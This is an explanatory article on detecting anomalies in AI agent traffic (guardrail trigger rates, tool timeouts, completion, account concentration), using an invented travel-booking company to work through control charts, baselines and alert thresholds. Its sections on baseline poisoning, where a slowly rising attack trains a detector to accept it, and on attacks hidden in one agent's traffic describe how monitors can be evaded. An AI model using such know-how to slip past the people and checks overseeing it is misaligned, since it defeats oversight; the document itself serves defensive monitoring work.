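# Anomaly detection in AI agent traffic: guardrail spikes, tool timeouts and concentrated use

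## What an agent's traffic contains and what gets recorded

Anomaly detection in AI agent traffic means tracking a few counts from a service that runs AI agents and investigating sudden changes in them. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a company's database. Operators count how often their safety filters fire, how often tools fail to respond in time, how many tasks finish, and how much of the use comes from a few customers. A jump in one of these counts can mean an attack, a supplier outage or a bug in a recent release. An operator who guesses wrong may suspend honest customers when the actual problem is a slow database, or restart servers while an intruder remains active.

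The worked examples use an invented company, Wrenfield, whose agent books and changes business trips. A session is one run of the agent on one user's task, from the request until the run ends. In a normal hour, 4,000 accounts start 10,000 sessions. Every session makes 8 tool calls (requests from the agent to an outside program), a simplification that keeps the arithmetic short. Safety filters fire in 1% of sessions, 0.5% of tool calls time out, and 90% of sessions finish their task.

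### The path of a request

Suppose a Wrenfield customer asks the agent to move a Thursday flight to Friday and tell the hotel. The message first goes through an input guardrail. A guardrail is a filter or classifier that checks inputs, outputs or actions and can block, reroute or flag them. This one checks for attempts to override the model's instructions.

If the message passes, Wrenfield's software sends it to the language model with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model may reply with an answer, but early in a session it more often proposes a tool call, such as looking up a booking. Another guardrail, the action check, examines the proposal before anything runs, since a harmless-sounding request can still lead the agent to cancel the wrong person's trip. The software then calls the tool and waits up to ten seconds for a result, which goes into the model's next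 input, and the loop starts again. Outside text therefore reaches the model through both user messages and tool results, and an attacker can use either.

When the model has no more tools to propose, it writes its reply, an output guardrail checks it, and the session reaches an end state. Wrenfield has four end states: completed, blocked, failed, and abandoned by the user. A session can also hang and never reach an end state.

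### What each step writes to the trace

A trace is the time-stamped record of the steps in a session. It consists of spans, each covering one operation, with a name, a start time, a duration, a status and a set of labelled values, its attributes. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains a common format for such records. Its conventions for generative AI fix the names of spans and attributes, so that software from different makers can read them. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that takes 45 seconds over a simple question, and shows the tree of spans in which its operator can look for the culprit: the model, a slow tool or a retry loop. For the Wrenfield customer the tree might look like this, a little simplified:

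```
invoke_agent trip-agent           29.7 s   account 2217, version 5.3
    guardrail (input)              0.1 s   pass
    chat                           1.3 s   2,140 tokens in, 58 out
    guardrail (action)             0.1 s   pass
    execute_tool find_booking      0.4 s
    chat                           1.2 s
    guardrail (action)             0.1 s   pass
    execute_tool search_flights   10.0 s   error: timeout
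    chat                           1.1 s
    guardrail (action)             0.1 s   pass
    execute_tool search_flights    0.9 s
    ... five more rounds          12.4 s
    chat                           1.9 s
    guardrail (output)             0.1 s   pass
```

The flight search timed out, the model proposed it again, and the repeat worked. The customer noticed a wait and nothing else.

Much of this has a standard field. For the top span, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* list the agent's name and version, the model requested and the model that responded, the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the reason the model stopped, and an error type if the operation failed. For a tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* list the tool's name, an identifier for the call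 and an error type. Example values for the error type include "timeout", the name of a programming exception and the bare status code 500, so an operator who counts only spans marked "timeout" may miss timeouts that some tools label differently.

These lists include a conversation identifier, which can serve as the session identifier, but they don't include the account. Wrenfield has to attach the account number itself. Without it, nobody can work out how much of the traffic comes from a handful of customers.

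Guardrail checks are also absent from the standard operations on those pages, so guardrail makers have defined their own spans. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* for its NeMo Guardrails library describes one span per guardrail that runs, with the guardrail's name, its type and a marker for whether it stopped the request. A Microsoft tracing module records the guardrail's decision, with an optional reason, and adds a separate event for each finding, with a risk category, a severity and a score. Anyone who runs both has to convert the records to a common format before counting them, and decide what counts as a firing. NVIDIA's marker covers blocks, while Microsoft's module records findings separately from the decision, so a guardrail could report a risk and still let the request through. Wrenfield counts every block, reroute and flag as a firing.

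Smaller differences can also distort the counts. NVIDIA's default engine records user and session identifiers if the application supplies them, but the request span of its newer, opt-in engine has neither. The default engine also builds its spans only after a request completes, so a request that hangs may leave no guardrail record.

These records include the text of a conversation only if the operator opts in. OpenTelemetry describes prompts and outputs as sensitive and bulky, and says instrumentation should leave them out by default. For production systems where data volume or privacy is a concern, it recommends storing the text elsewhere, with separate access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. Wrenfield can compute all its rates from the remaining metadata, but an investigator needs the text to find out what the blocked requests contained.

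The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August this repository had the status "Development" and no official release. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice at the old address, only points to the new one, and the field lists above predate the move. The database maker Greptime (2026) lists earlier changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including the renaming of the field that identifies the model's supplier from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. The security practitioner Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, warns that a dashboard that filters on an outdated name can lose part of its data without showing any error, and advises teams to manage field names as a versioned contract and to check regularly that the dashboard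 still covers the traffic it should.

Coverage is also incomplete. Mapping each agent framework to the conventions and testing the result takes "substantial engineering time", according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of that work. Many companies route their model calls through a gateway, a relay that logs and controls them. Wang points out that tool calls that don't pass through the gateway need their own instrumentation. Without it, they are missing from every count of tool calls.

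### The four signals as fractions

| Signal | Numerator | Denominator | Wrenfield in a normal hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail trigger rate | Sessions in which a guardrail fires at least once | All sessions | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
| Tool timeout rate | Tool calls with no answer within the allowed time | All tool calls | 400 / 80,000 = 0.5% |
| Completion rate | Started sessions that finish their task by a stated test | All started sessions | 9,000 / 10,000 = 90% |
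| Query concentration | Queries from the busiest 1% of accounts | All queries | No lower than 100 / 10,000 = 1% |

A query is the user's request that opens a session, so Wrenfield has as many queries as sessions. The busiest 1% of its accounts are 40 accounts. If all accounts used the service equally, those 40 would send 100 of the 10,000 queries in an hour, or 1%, which is the lowest their share can be. If one account sent 1,000 of those queries, the share would be at least 10%.

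The completion rate depends on the stated test for completion. The trace records why the model stopped generating, but the value "stop" means only that the text ended, so it also appears when an agent gives up. Wrenfield counts a session as completed when its booking system holds the change the user asked for. Where no such record exists, an operator can have another model or a set of rules judge the outcome. The conventions include a standard event for recording that verdict, though Wang stresses that OpenTelemetry does not do the judging.

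The choice of denominator affects what a signal can reveal. For example, the 100 sessions an hour in which a guardrail fires are 1% of all sessions, whether 100 accounts each trigger the guardrail once or one account triggers it 100 times. But the share of accounts with at least one trigger is 2.5% in the first case and 0.025% in the second.

Counting over checks shows repeated refusals within a session, which counting over sessions misses. Wrenfield runs 10 checks per session (one on the input, eight on actions and one on the output), or 100,000 an hour. Normally about 100 of them fire, which is 0.1%. Suppose that in each of the 100 affected sessions the agent keeps proposing the same forbidden action and is refused 50 times. The trigger rate over sessions stays at 1%, but the share of checks that fire rises to nearly 5%.

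The same number of timeouts can affect many sessions or few. If the 400 timeouts occur at random, the chance that a session of 8 calls contains at least one is 1 − 0.995⁸, or about 3.9%, so about 390 sessions are affected. If a few sessions depend wholly on a broken tool, all 400 can fall in just 50 sessions, eight in each, or 0.5% of sessions. Pooling all tools also hides problems with individual tools. If flight search receives 8,000 of the 80,000 calls and accounts for every timeout, its own timeout rate is 5%, ten times the figure on the dashboard.

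Sessions that never end can make the completion rate misleading. Suppose 2,000 of the hour's 10,000 sessions hang and the other 8,000 complete at the usual 90%, which makes 7,200 completions. The completion rate is still 90% if it is calculated from the sessions that ended, but 72% if it is calculated from the sessions that started. The table therefore defines the rate using started sessions. Under this definition, a slow session looks like a failure until it finishes, so Wrenfield has to wait a while after the hour closes before computing the figure.

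All of this assumes that the records are complete. To save storage, an operator might keep every trace with a guardrail trigger and only a tenth of the rest. If 100 of 10,000 traces have a trigger, the operator stores those 100 and 990 others. The trigger rate in the stored traces is then 9.2% instead of the true 1%, so the operator has to count triggers and total traces before sampling.

Accidental loss is harder to notice. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) notes that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Error rates can also stay low while one transfer between services silently drops events. If half of Wrenfield's guardrail spans were lost on the way to storage, the trigger rate would fall towards 0.5% and the hour would look quieter than it was. Comparing the number of spans with the number of sessions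 would reveal the loss, because 10,000 sessions should produce 100,000 guardrail spans and only 50,000 would have arrived.

### Anomalies, attacks and faults

The baseline for a signal is the range of values the operator expects at that hour and in that segment of the traffic. An anomaly is a departure from the baseline too large to attribute to ordinary variation, whatever the cause. When Wrenfield's trigger rate goes from 1% to 3%, guardrails are firing in 300 sessions an hour, but the rate alone doesn't show why. Somebody may be trying out ways to reach other customers' bookings. Wrenfield may have shipped a filter at noon that blocks ordinary requests. Or an airline may have cancelled its flights for the day, leaving a few hundred travellers asking for refunds that the rules do not allow and the action check correctly refuses.

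The attempt to reach other people's bookings is an attack, meaning a deliberate act against the service or its users. The bad filter is a fault, meaning a mechanical cause such as a bug, a bad release, an overload or a failed supplier. An alert about the stranded travellers would be a false alarm, because neither an attack nor a fault caused it.

An attack differs from a fault in its intent, which none of the four fractions measures. If someone floods the flight search until it stops answering, the timeout rate rises just as it does when the supplier's disk fills up. Commercial detectors have the same ambiguity. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, which describes a product that reads whole sessions, puts "intentional or runaway" over-consumption of resources into a single category.

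AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* sends performance anomalies to automated investigation, changes in the agent's behaviour to human review, and anything relevant to security to immediate escalation. That should make urgent alerts harder to miss among routine ones. But it sorts alerts by symptom, so the flood on the flight search would first go to automated investigation as a performance problem.

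AWS's advice to compare the timing of anomalies with deployments is more useful at this stage, and the version field in the trace makes it possible to check individual sessions. If the extra triggers all come from sessions on the noon release, while sessions still on the old one trigger at 1%, the release is the first thing to check. Wrenfield needs theguardrail's version as well as the agent's for that comparison. NVIDIA's list of guardrail attributes has no field for the guardrail's version, so an operator who uses that library has to add one in advance.

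## How to decide that a change is an anomaly

Guardrails fire in about 100 Wrenfield sessions an hour. A count of 112 means nothing on its own, but a count of 300 needs a look. A detector is a rule that sets a threshold between the two. If the threshold is too low, the people on call learn to ignore the alerts, and if it is too high, an intruder can avoid triggering one.

### Limits for a single hour

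The simplest detector is a fixed threshold, such as an alert whenever the trigger rate passes 2%, which requires no historical data. The monitoring company Dynatrace recommends it in *Best practices for avoiding overalerting* (2026) for hard limits such as a full disk or a ceiling on the error rate. It works badly for traffic that rises and falls. If the underlying trigger rate is 1% and only 100 sessions start in the hour after 3 a.m., chance alone will produce at least three triggers, enough to set off the alert, in 8% of such hours. During a daytime hour with 10,000 sessions, 190 triggers would not set off the alert, even though that is nearly double the usual 100.

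A binomial control limit makes the allowance depend on the number of sessions. If each of n sessions has the same chance p of a trigger, independently of the others, the count has mean np and a standard deviation (its typical distance from the mean, written σ) of √(np(1−p)). The usual limits lie three standard deviations from the mean:

```
limits for a count:  np ± 3 √( np(1−p) )
limits for a rate:   p  ± 3 √( p(1−p)/n )
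```

For guardrail triggers, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is √99, or about 10, so the upper limit is about 130. Timeouts average 400 with a standard deviation of 20, so their upper limit is 460, or 0.575% of tool calls. The completion rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so its lower limit is 89.1%. Wrenfield should also watch the lower limit for triggers, about 70, because triggers fall when a guardrail stops running. The spread of query concentration has to be estimated from its own past values, because concentration is not a count of independent events.

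### Small changes that last

If a release raises the number of sessions that trigger guardrails from 100 to 110 an hour, the shift is one standard deviation. A three-sigma limit takes 44 hours on average to detect this shift because it tests each hour separately. A detector for small, lasting shifts has to combine evidence from multiple hours.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does this directly. Write y for an hour's distance from the mean in standard deviations, y = (x − μ)/σ. The rule for rises is

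```
C(i) = max( 0, C(i−1) + y(i) − k ),   alert when C(i) > h
```

with k = ½ and h = 5 as common choices. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains the two departures from a plain sum. Subtracting k makes the total drift down while nothing is wrong, and stopping it at zero throws away old evidence of normality that would otherwise delay the next alert. The best k is half the shift the operator wants to catch. In Wrenfield's counts, the rule amounts to subtracting 105 from each hour's triggers, adding the result to a total that can't go below zero, and alerting when the total passes 50:

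| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 112 | 104 | 117 | 109 | 121 | 108 | 115 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 18 | 22 | 38 | 41 | 51 |

The seventh hour raises an alert even though no single hour comes near 130. The table also helps to date the change. Bourazas estimates that a shift starts just after the total was last zero, which here is hour 1, and Wrenfield can compare that hour with its release log. A second, mirror-image total detects falls.

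The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives recent hours more weight than old ones:

```
z(i) = λ x(i) + (1−λ) z(i−1)
limits: μ ± L σ √( λ/(2−λ) · [1 − (1−λ)^(2i)] )
```

With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the square root soon approaches one third, so Wrenfield's upper limit for the average is about 110. A larger λ makes the EWMA behave more like a single-hour limit, and a smaller λ makes it behave more like a CUSUM.

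The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of observations each detector needs. With one observation an hour, and σ rounded to 10, its figures translate to Wrenfield as follows:

| Triggers an hour | Shift | Three-sigma limit | EWMA (λ = 0.2) | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 370 hours | 465 hours | 465 hours |
| 105 | 0.5σ | 155 | 40 | 38 |
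| 110 | 1σ | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 120 | 2σ | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 130 | 3σ | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 150 | 5σ | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The top row shows the average time to a false alarm, counting both rises and falls. In the rows below it, the CUSUM and the EWMA detect small shifts much faster than the single-hour limit, but the single-hour limit becomes faster at about three standard deviations. Both the chapter and Bourazas mention running a CUSUM and a single-hour limit side by side, which adds almost no work for an operator.

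The chapter describes restarting the CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero, which suits the hours after a repair. The CUSUM then detects a remaining one-sigma shift in 6.35 observations on average instead of 10.4, while the average time to a false alarm drops only from 465 observations to 430. An operator who has just rolled back a release would learn sooner if the rollback did not help.

### Baselines for traffic with a daily rhythm

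These formulas assume that the mean and standard deviation are known, but in a travel agent's traffic both depend on the hour and the day. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (Hochenbaum, Vallis and Kejariwal, 2017) describes how the usual rules failed on Twitter's production data. A three-sigma limit over the whole series caught extreme values but missed anomalies that stayed within the daily swing. Moving averages smoothed out most of those anomalies and lagged behind the traffic.

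One method splits each value into a slow trend, a repeating seasonal part and a remainder, and tests only the remainder. A night-time surge then stands out even if its level would be normal at noon. The method also replaces the mean with the median, because a single extreme value can shift the mean by any amount, while the median stays reliable until half the data are bad. It replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median. For normally distributed data, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation.

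Suppose Wrenfield sets its limit for 10 a.m. from the last ten weekdays, when the guardrails fired in 78, 116, 95, 131, 89, 104, 115, 84, 300 and 101 sessions. The count of 300 came from an attack that nobody noticed.

| | Centre | Estimate of σ | Three-sigma limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 121 | 65 | 316 |
| Median and MAD | 102.5 | 20 | 162.5 |

With the first limit, the same attacker could come back at the same strength and raise no alert.

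Seasonal baselines are the right default for anything that follows human working hours, and Dynatrace recommends them for user-facing metrics generally. They catch changes that are unusually large for the hour, even when the values are within the day's normal range.

### Why real limits are wider

The MAD in that example gave a standard deviation of 20, twice the binomial figure. Real counts often vary more than the binomial predicts because sessions from the same user are not independent. When the guardrail blocks a traveller's request, the traveller will often rephrase it and try again. Suppose the 100 triggers an hour come from 25 people who each set off the guardrail in four sessions. The number of people varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of about 5, and each person adds four triggers, so the trigger count has a standard deviation of about 20. In general, if each person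 sets off the guardrail m times, the standard deviation is about √(m × mean), where the mean is the average trigger count.

The three-sigma limit should then be 160. At 130, it would be only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal hour would exceed it 6.7% of the time, or about once every 15 hours. If failures clump in the same way, for example because one broken supplier causes every session that needs it to fail, the completion limit drops from 89.1% to 88.2%.

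Values in neighbouring hours also tend to be similar, which causes false alarms, particularly with the CUSUM. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM that should run for 200 observations before a false alarm runs for only 38 when successive values have a correlation of 0.5. The standard remedy is to predict each value from the ones before it and feed the prediction errors to the CUSUM.

σ is also an estimate, and if the estimate is too low, every limit is too tight. In a simulated case with 100 past observations, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* widens the EWMA multiplier from 2.938 to 3.384 to be 90% sure of achieving the intended time between false alarms.

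A sensible rule is to take the spread from the service's own history and use the binomial figure only as a floor.

### When counts are small

Now suppose Wrenfield runs 20 agents, one for each country it serves, and each handles 500 sessions an hour. Each agent would average 5 triggers an hour, with a binomial standard deviation of 2.2, so the three-sigma limit is 11.7. Under the normal approximation, the chance of exceeding this limit is 0.135%. The exact binomial chance of 12 or more triggers is 0.52%, almost four times as high, because small counts have a longer upper tail. To keep the chance below 0.135%, the alert threshold has to be 14 triggers. A lower limit would not be useful, because each agent will have an hour with no triggers about once in 150 hours by chance.

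A longer window can detect smaller rises in the trigger rate. Over four hours, the expected count is 20 triggers and the limit is about 33, so a rise from 1% to 1.7% is enough to reach the limit, compared with a rise to 2.8% over one hour. Bourazas also gives a CUSUM for counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events. To detect a rise from λ₀ to λ₁, the operator subtracts (λ₁ − λ₀)/(ln λ₁ − ln λ₀) from each hour's count. For a doubling from 5 to 10, that is 7.2. Because the counts are whole numbers, only certain false-alarm rates are possible.

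The other obvious step is to pool the agents. Dynatrace advises alerting on aggregated data and then looking for the responsible part. It gives the example of alerts split by app version, which multiply with every release. For Wrenfield, however, pooling can delay detection. If one country's agent goes from 5 triggers an hour to 15, the total only rises from 100 to 110, and the CUSUM needs ten hours to detect that, even with the binomial spread. The agent's own limit of 14 would probably catch it in the first hour or two. Since an attacker may well stay with one agent, Wrenfield has reason to monitor both the total and each agent, even though this requires more tests.

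*Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter in Google's site reliability workbook, suggests generating artificial requests for services with little traffic. Wrenfield could run a scripted session every few minutes with a request that the guardrail must refuse, and would find out quickly if the guardrail had stopped working. Google warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures that only real users meet, so Wrenfield would need to count these sessions separately from real ones.

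### False alarms and the share of alerts that are real

Four signals, 20 agents and 24 hourly windows make 1,920 tests a day. With one-sided limits and a normal approximation, a service with no real anomaly exceeds a two-sigma limit in 2.275% of tests and a three-sigma limit in 0.135%. That is about 44 false alarms a day at two sigma and 2.6 at three. Reducing this to one a month requires a limit of about 4.1 standard deviations. These figures assume that σ is right. The small-count problem alone would cause about 2.5 false alarms a day from the trigger signal at a nominal three sigma.

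Dynatrace's rule of thumb is that an alert should be active at most 0.1% of the time. Applying this limit to each of Wrenfield's 80 series still allows about two hours of active alerts a day, combined across the series.

A customary alarm threshold can produce many false alarms when batches are small. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew daily batches from an unchanging set of census records and ran common detectors on them for 30 simulated days, so any alarm was false. One detector, the population stability index, compares the shares of records that fall into ten bins, and its customary alarm threshold is 0.2 whatever the batch size. With 50 records a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it did so on an average of 12.2 days, with 200 on 1.6 days, and with 300 or more on none. A batch of 50 records puts only about five in each bin, so the shares vary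 a lot by chance.

Requiring a change to persist also reduces false alarms. Dynatrace suggests three violations in five one-minute samples as a starting point. If the samples were independent, a two-sigma limit would meet that condition by chance in about 0.011% of five-sample windows, a twelfth of the rate for a single three-sigma test. The benefit is smaller if the samples are correlated. Google advises against requiring the value to stay over the limit without a break. In its example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten. The three-in-five rule would detect these failures, but a rule requiring ten unbroken minutes never fires.

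Counting false alarms is only half of the calculation, since what the person on call wants to know is how likely this particular alert is to be real. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper from 2000, answers with Bayes' theorem. Write I for an intrusion and A for an alert:

```
                      P(I) · P(A|I)
P(I|A) = ─────────────────────────────────────
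          P(I) · P(A|I)  +  P(not I) · P(A|not I)
```

P(A|I) is the detection rate, P(A|not I) is the false alarm rate, and P(I) is the base rate, meaning how common intrusions are. Axelsson imagines a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of alerts would be real even if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% would be real if it caught 70% of them. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alerts would be real. The share of real alerts depends mostly on the false alarm rate because nearly all the records are innocent.

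For Wrenfield, let I stand for any attack or fault. Suppose one such event a day shows up in a single test, and lifts the signal by 4.3 standard deviations:

| Limit | Chance of catching it | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 99% | 44 | 2% |
| 3σ | 90% | 2.6 | 26% |
| 4.1σ | 56–58% | about 0.03–0.04 | about 94% |

Every row in the table has a drawback. People will believe the alerts in the last row, but that row misses more than two in five events. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, but he thought studies of operators in power stations and mills suggested that most lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. By that standard, even the middle row has too many false alarms. The table also leaves out alerts with a real but innocent cause, such as the travellers whose flights an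 airline cancelled, so the actual shares are lower.

The detection rate may be much lower as well. Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, scripted 75 login scenarios on a test network, some normal and some hostile, and ran the statistical detector of OpenSearch, an open-source search and monitoring package. The detector missed 74.5% of the anomalous scenarios, and 17 of the 20 borderline ones. The test was small and did not involve agents. Still, if Wrenfield's three-sigma detector caught only a quarter of real events, 9% of its alerts would be real instead of 26%.

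An event that affects several signals or lasts several hours gives a detector more chances to catch it than the table accounts for. This is a good reason to combine alerts about the same agent before calling anyone. The same base-rate formula applies to trained detectors that read whole sessions, regardless of their precision in a laboratory test.

### Burn-rate alerts

All the detectors so far measure how unexpected a change is, whereas Google's burn-rate alerts measure errors against a promised level of service. This service-level objective (SLO) might be that 99% of tool calls over 30 days get an answer in time. The remaining 1% is the error budget. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the budget, so a burn rate of 1 uses up the budget in exactly 30 days and a burn rate of 10 uses it up in three.

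An alert fires when a set share of the budget has gone within a window. The threshold follows from

```
burn rate = share of budget × hours in the period / hours in the window
```

Using 2% of a 720-hour budget in one hour gives a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 / 1 = 14.4. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* uses the same threshold in a commercial product. Google combines four such rules, two that page someone immediately and two that open a ticket to be handled on a working day. The last two columns apply these rules to Wrenfield, with targets of 99% for tool calls and 90% for completion.

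| Long window | Short window | Budget used | Burn rate | Response | Timeouts above | Completion below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | 14.4 | page | 14.4% | impossible |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | 6 | page | 6% | 40% |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | 3 | ticket | 3% | 70% |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | 1 | ticket | 1% | 90% |

The rate has to exceed the threshold over both windows. The long window ensures that the damage is serious enough to call someone, and the short window stops the alert soon after the problem ends. With the one-hour window alone, an alert could continue for most of an hour after the repair.

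If every tool call at Wrenfield timed out, the hourly average would pass 14.4% in under nine minutes. A rise in timeouts from 0.5% to 1.5% would add 800 timeouts an hour, or 40 binomial standard deviations, and a control limit would flag it at once. But its burn rate is only 1.5, which is too low to trigger a page, so a ticket opens after about 36 hours, when the three-day average passes 1%. That may be the right amount of attention for a fault that a retry usually fixes.

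Completion rate fits this scheme poorly. Google points out that the one-hour page can never fire for a 90% target, because a total outage uses only 1.4% of the monthly error budget in an hour. Wrenfield's completion rate is also normally 90%, so ordinary variation would keep the three-day ticket open about half the time. Wrenfield would do better to count only sessions that end as failed, leaving out those that the user abandoned or a guardrail blocked. If 2% of sessions normally fail and the objective allows 3%, the one-hour page fires when 43% of sessions fail.

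Burn-rate alerts are good at detecting faults but weak at detecting attacks, because three sessions in which an intruder reads other people's bookings use no more of a monthly error budget than three slow searches.

### AWS's thresholds against the arithmetic

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* gives the most concrete published advice for agents. It recommends collecting two to four weeks of data, then warning at two standard deviations and treating three as critical. It also suggests fixed multiples as initial thresholds: five times the session average token use for reasoning loops, three times the baseline rate for surges in tool calls, a doubling of stored memory within an hour, and twice the historical average cost for multi-agent workflows.

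Even with nothing wrong, two-sigma warnings on Wrenfield's 80 series would arrive every 33 minutes on average. They can be logged or change the colour of a dashboard, but nobody should receive them as messages. The critical level would produce 2.6 false alarms a day, which is tolerable for a team that checks alerts during working hours but too many for alerts that wake people. Dynatrace's advice suits these false-alarm rates better. It recommends starting with loose limits, recording violations as silent events for two to four weeks, and tightening the limits only after seeing how often violations occur.

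Two to four weeks of history also provides little data for hourly baselines. If each of the 168 hours in a week has its own baseline, four weeks supply only four values per hour, too few to estimate a spread reliably. Pooling the weekdays gives 20 values for 10 a.m., which is workable, though a month may still contain no public holiday. The anomaly detector in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, trains on at most two weeks of data, according to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*. The third and fourth weeks therefore help the operator choose settings, but the detector does not train on them.

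The fixed multiples have a different weakness, because the same multiple can be extreme for one count and trivial for another. AWS did not propose doubling as a threshold for guardrail triggers, but applying it to them shows the problem. For the whole service, a doubling to 200 triggers an hour is five standard deviations above the mean, even with the wider spread of 20. For a single agent, a doubling to 10 or more triggers happens by chance in 3% of hours, or about 15 false alarms a day across 20 agents.

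Whether an operator applies the multiple to an agent's total or to each session is just as important. One of Wrenfield's agents makes 4,000 tool calls an hour. A session stuck in a loop that adds 1,000 calls raises the total by a quarter, far short of the threefold rise that AWS's rule for tool storms requires. A rule on each session would catch the loop early, but it runs 10,000 times an hour. If one legitimate session in a thousand uses five times the average number of tokens, that rule produces 240 false alarms a day. The per-session rule works better as an automatic cap than as an alert to a person.

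### Baselines that learn from an attack

A baseline is less reliable if the period used to compute it included abnormal traffic. CloudWatch keeps retraining its model, so a recent surge affects its band of expected values. AWS tells users who find spikes in that band to check the previous 14 days for a surge. An attack that went unnoticed last week therefore widens this week's limits, as the attack with 300 triggers did to the mean-based limit at 10 a.m.

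AWS lets users exclude chosen periods from training, which is the right way to handle known attacks, outages and bad releases. Users can't exclude an attack that nobody found, but using a median helps if the attack fills less than half of the baseline period and the measure of spread is also robust. One recipe in the CloudWatch documentation adds three ordinary standard deviations, which aren't robust, to a median. On the ten mornings above, its limit would be just under 300, nearly as useless as the limit based on the mean.

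When a metric moves to a new level for a legitimate reason, CloudWatch's anomaly detection band can take several hours to adapt, according to AWS, and false alarms may continue until it does. An operator may respond by retraining immediately on the new level. Someone should first confirm that the change has a harmless cause, because retraining makes the detector treat the new level as normal, whatever caused it.

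An attacker can also exploit the retraining. Axelsson noted that an intruder might teach a self-learning detector to accept his activity. Suppose Wrenfield's baseline is the median of the last 14 days, with a three-sigma limit that allows for clumps of four triggers. An attacker raises the number of triggers by 1% a day. The baseline follows about a week behind, so the current level is never more than about 8% above it. At first this produces roughly one alert a week, compared with one a month for a quiet service, and each looks like ordinary noise. After 110 days, both the number of triggers and the baseline have roughly tripled.

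*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested slow poisoning on a continually retrained detector, a neural network that predicts sensor signals. The poisoning shifted the detector somewhat, but larger shifts raised an alert. A rolling median lacks this resistance, so a patient attacker can shift it further without raising an alert.

To catch the slow attack, Wrenfield can add a second baseline by freezing the figures from a month that someone has checked, and run a CUSUM against it. By the tenth day of the attack, the count is 10% above the frozen mean, which is half of the wider standard deviation. A CUSUM takes 38 hours on average to find a lasting shift of that size, so it would probably detect the attack within two weeks. A frozen baseline goes stale, though. AWS warns that one fixed at deployment will eventually flag every day, and recommends rolling windows, updated weekly for agents that are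 still changing and monthly or less often for stable ones. Wrenfield can keep the rolling baseline for sudden jumps, and update the frozen one only when someone has examined the difference between the two and can explain it.

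## Sudden rises in guardrail triggers

A rise in Wrenfield's guardrail triggers from 100 to 300 an hour is far too large to be ordinary variation. People may be sending more hostile requests. A guardrail may have become stricter, or broken. Customers may have begun a new kind of legitimate work that looks like something forbidden. Or the agent may be repeatedly retrying an action that a guardrail has refused.

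The total number of triggers looks the same in all these cases, but they differ in which rule fired, which guardrail version was running, which accounts the sessions belonged to, and whether the service has handled similar text before.

### Splitting the count

The quickest way to break down a spike is by rule. Wrenfield's action check has one rule against opening other customers' bookings, another against refunds outside the fare conditions, and several more. A jump in triggers for one rule narrows the search for the cause, while a similar jump for every rule suggests a problem in something they share, such as the classifier behind them. One session can trigger two rules, so the counts per rule may add up to more than 300. These counts are also small, so they need higher limits.

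A rule can fire more often because more sessions are of the kind that tends to set it off, or because each such session has become more likely to do so. Sorting the sessions by kind of request separates the two effects:

```
change in triggers = Σ (new sessions − old sessions) × old rate
                   + Σ new sessions × (new rate − old rate)
```

Suppose group bookings normally make up 500 sessions an hour, and a rule against bulk purchases fires in 8% of them.

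| | Group bookings | Trigger rate in group bookings | Triggers in group bookings | Other triggers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hour | 500 | 8% | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Trade fair | 3,000 | 8% | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Stricter rule | 500 | 48% | 240 | 60 | 300 |

The trade fair adds 2,500 sessions at the old rate, so the first line of the formula accounts for all 200 extra triggers. Under the stricter rule, the second line accounts for all 200. The trigger rate over all sessions is 2.4% during the fair and 3% under the stricter rule, and nobody could tell from that rate which of the two had happened.

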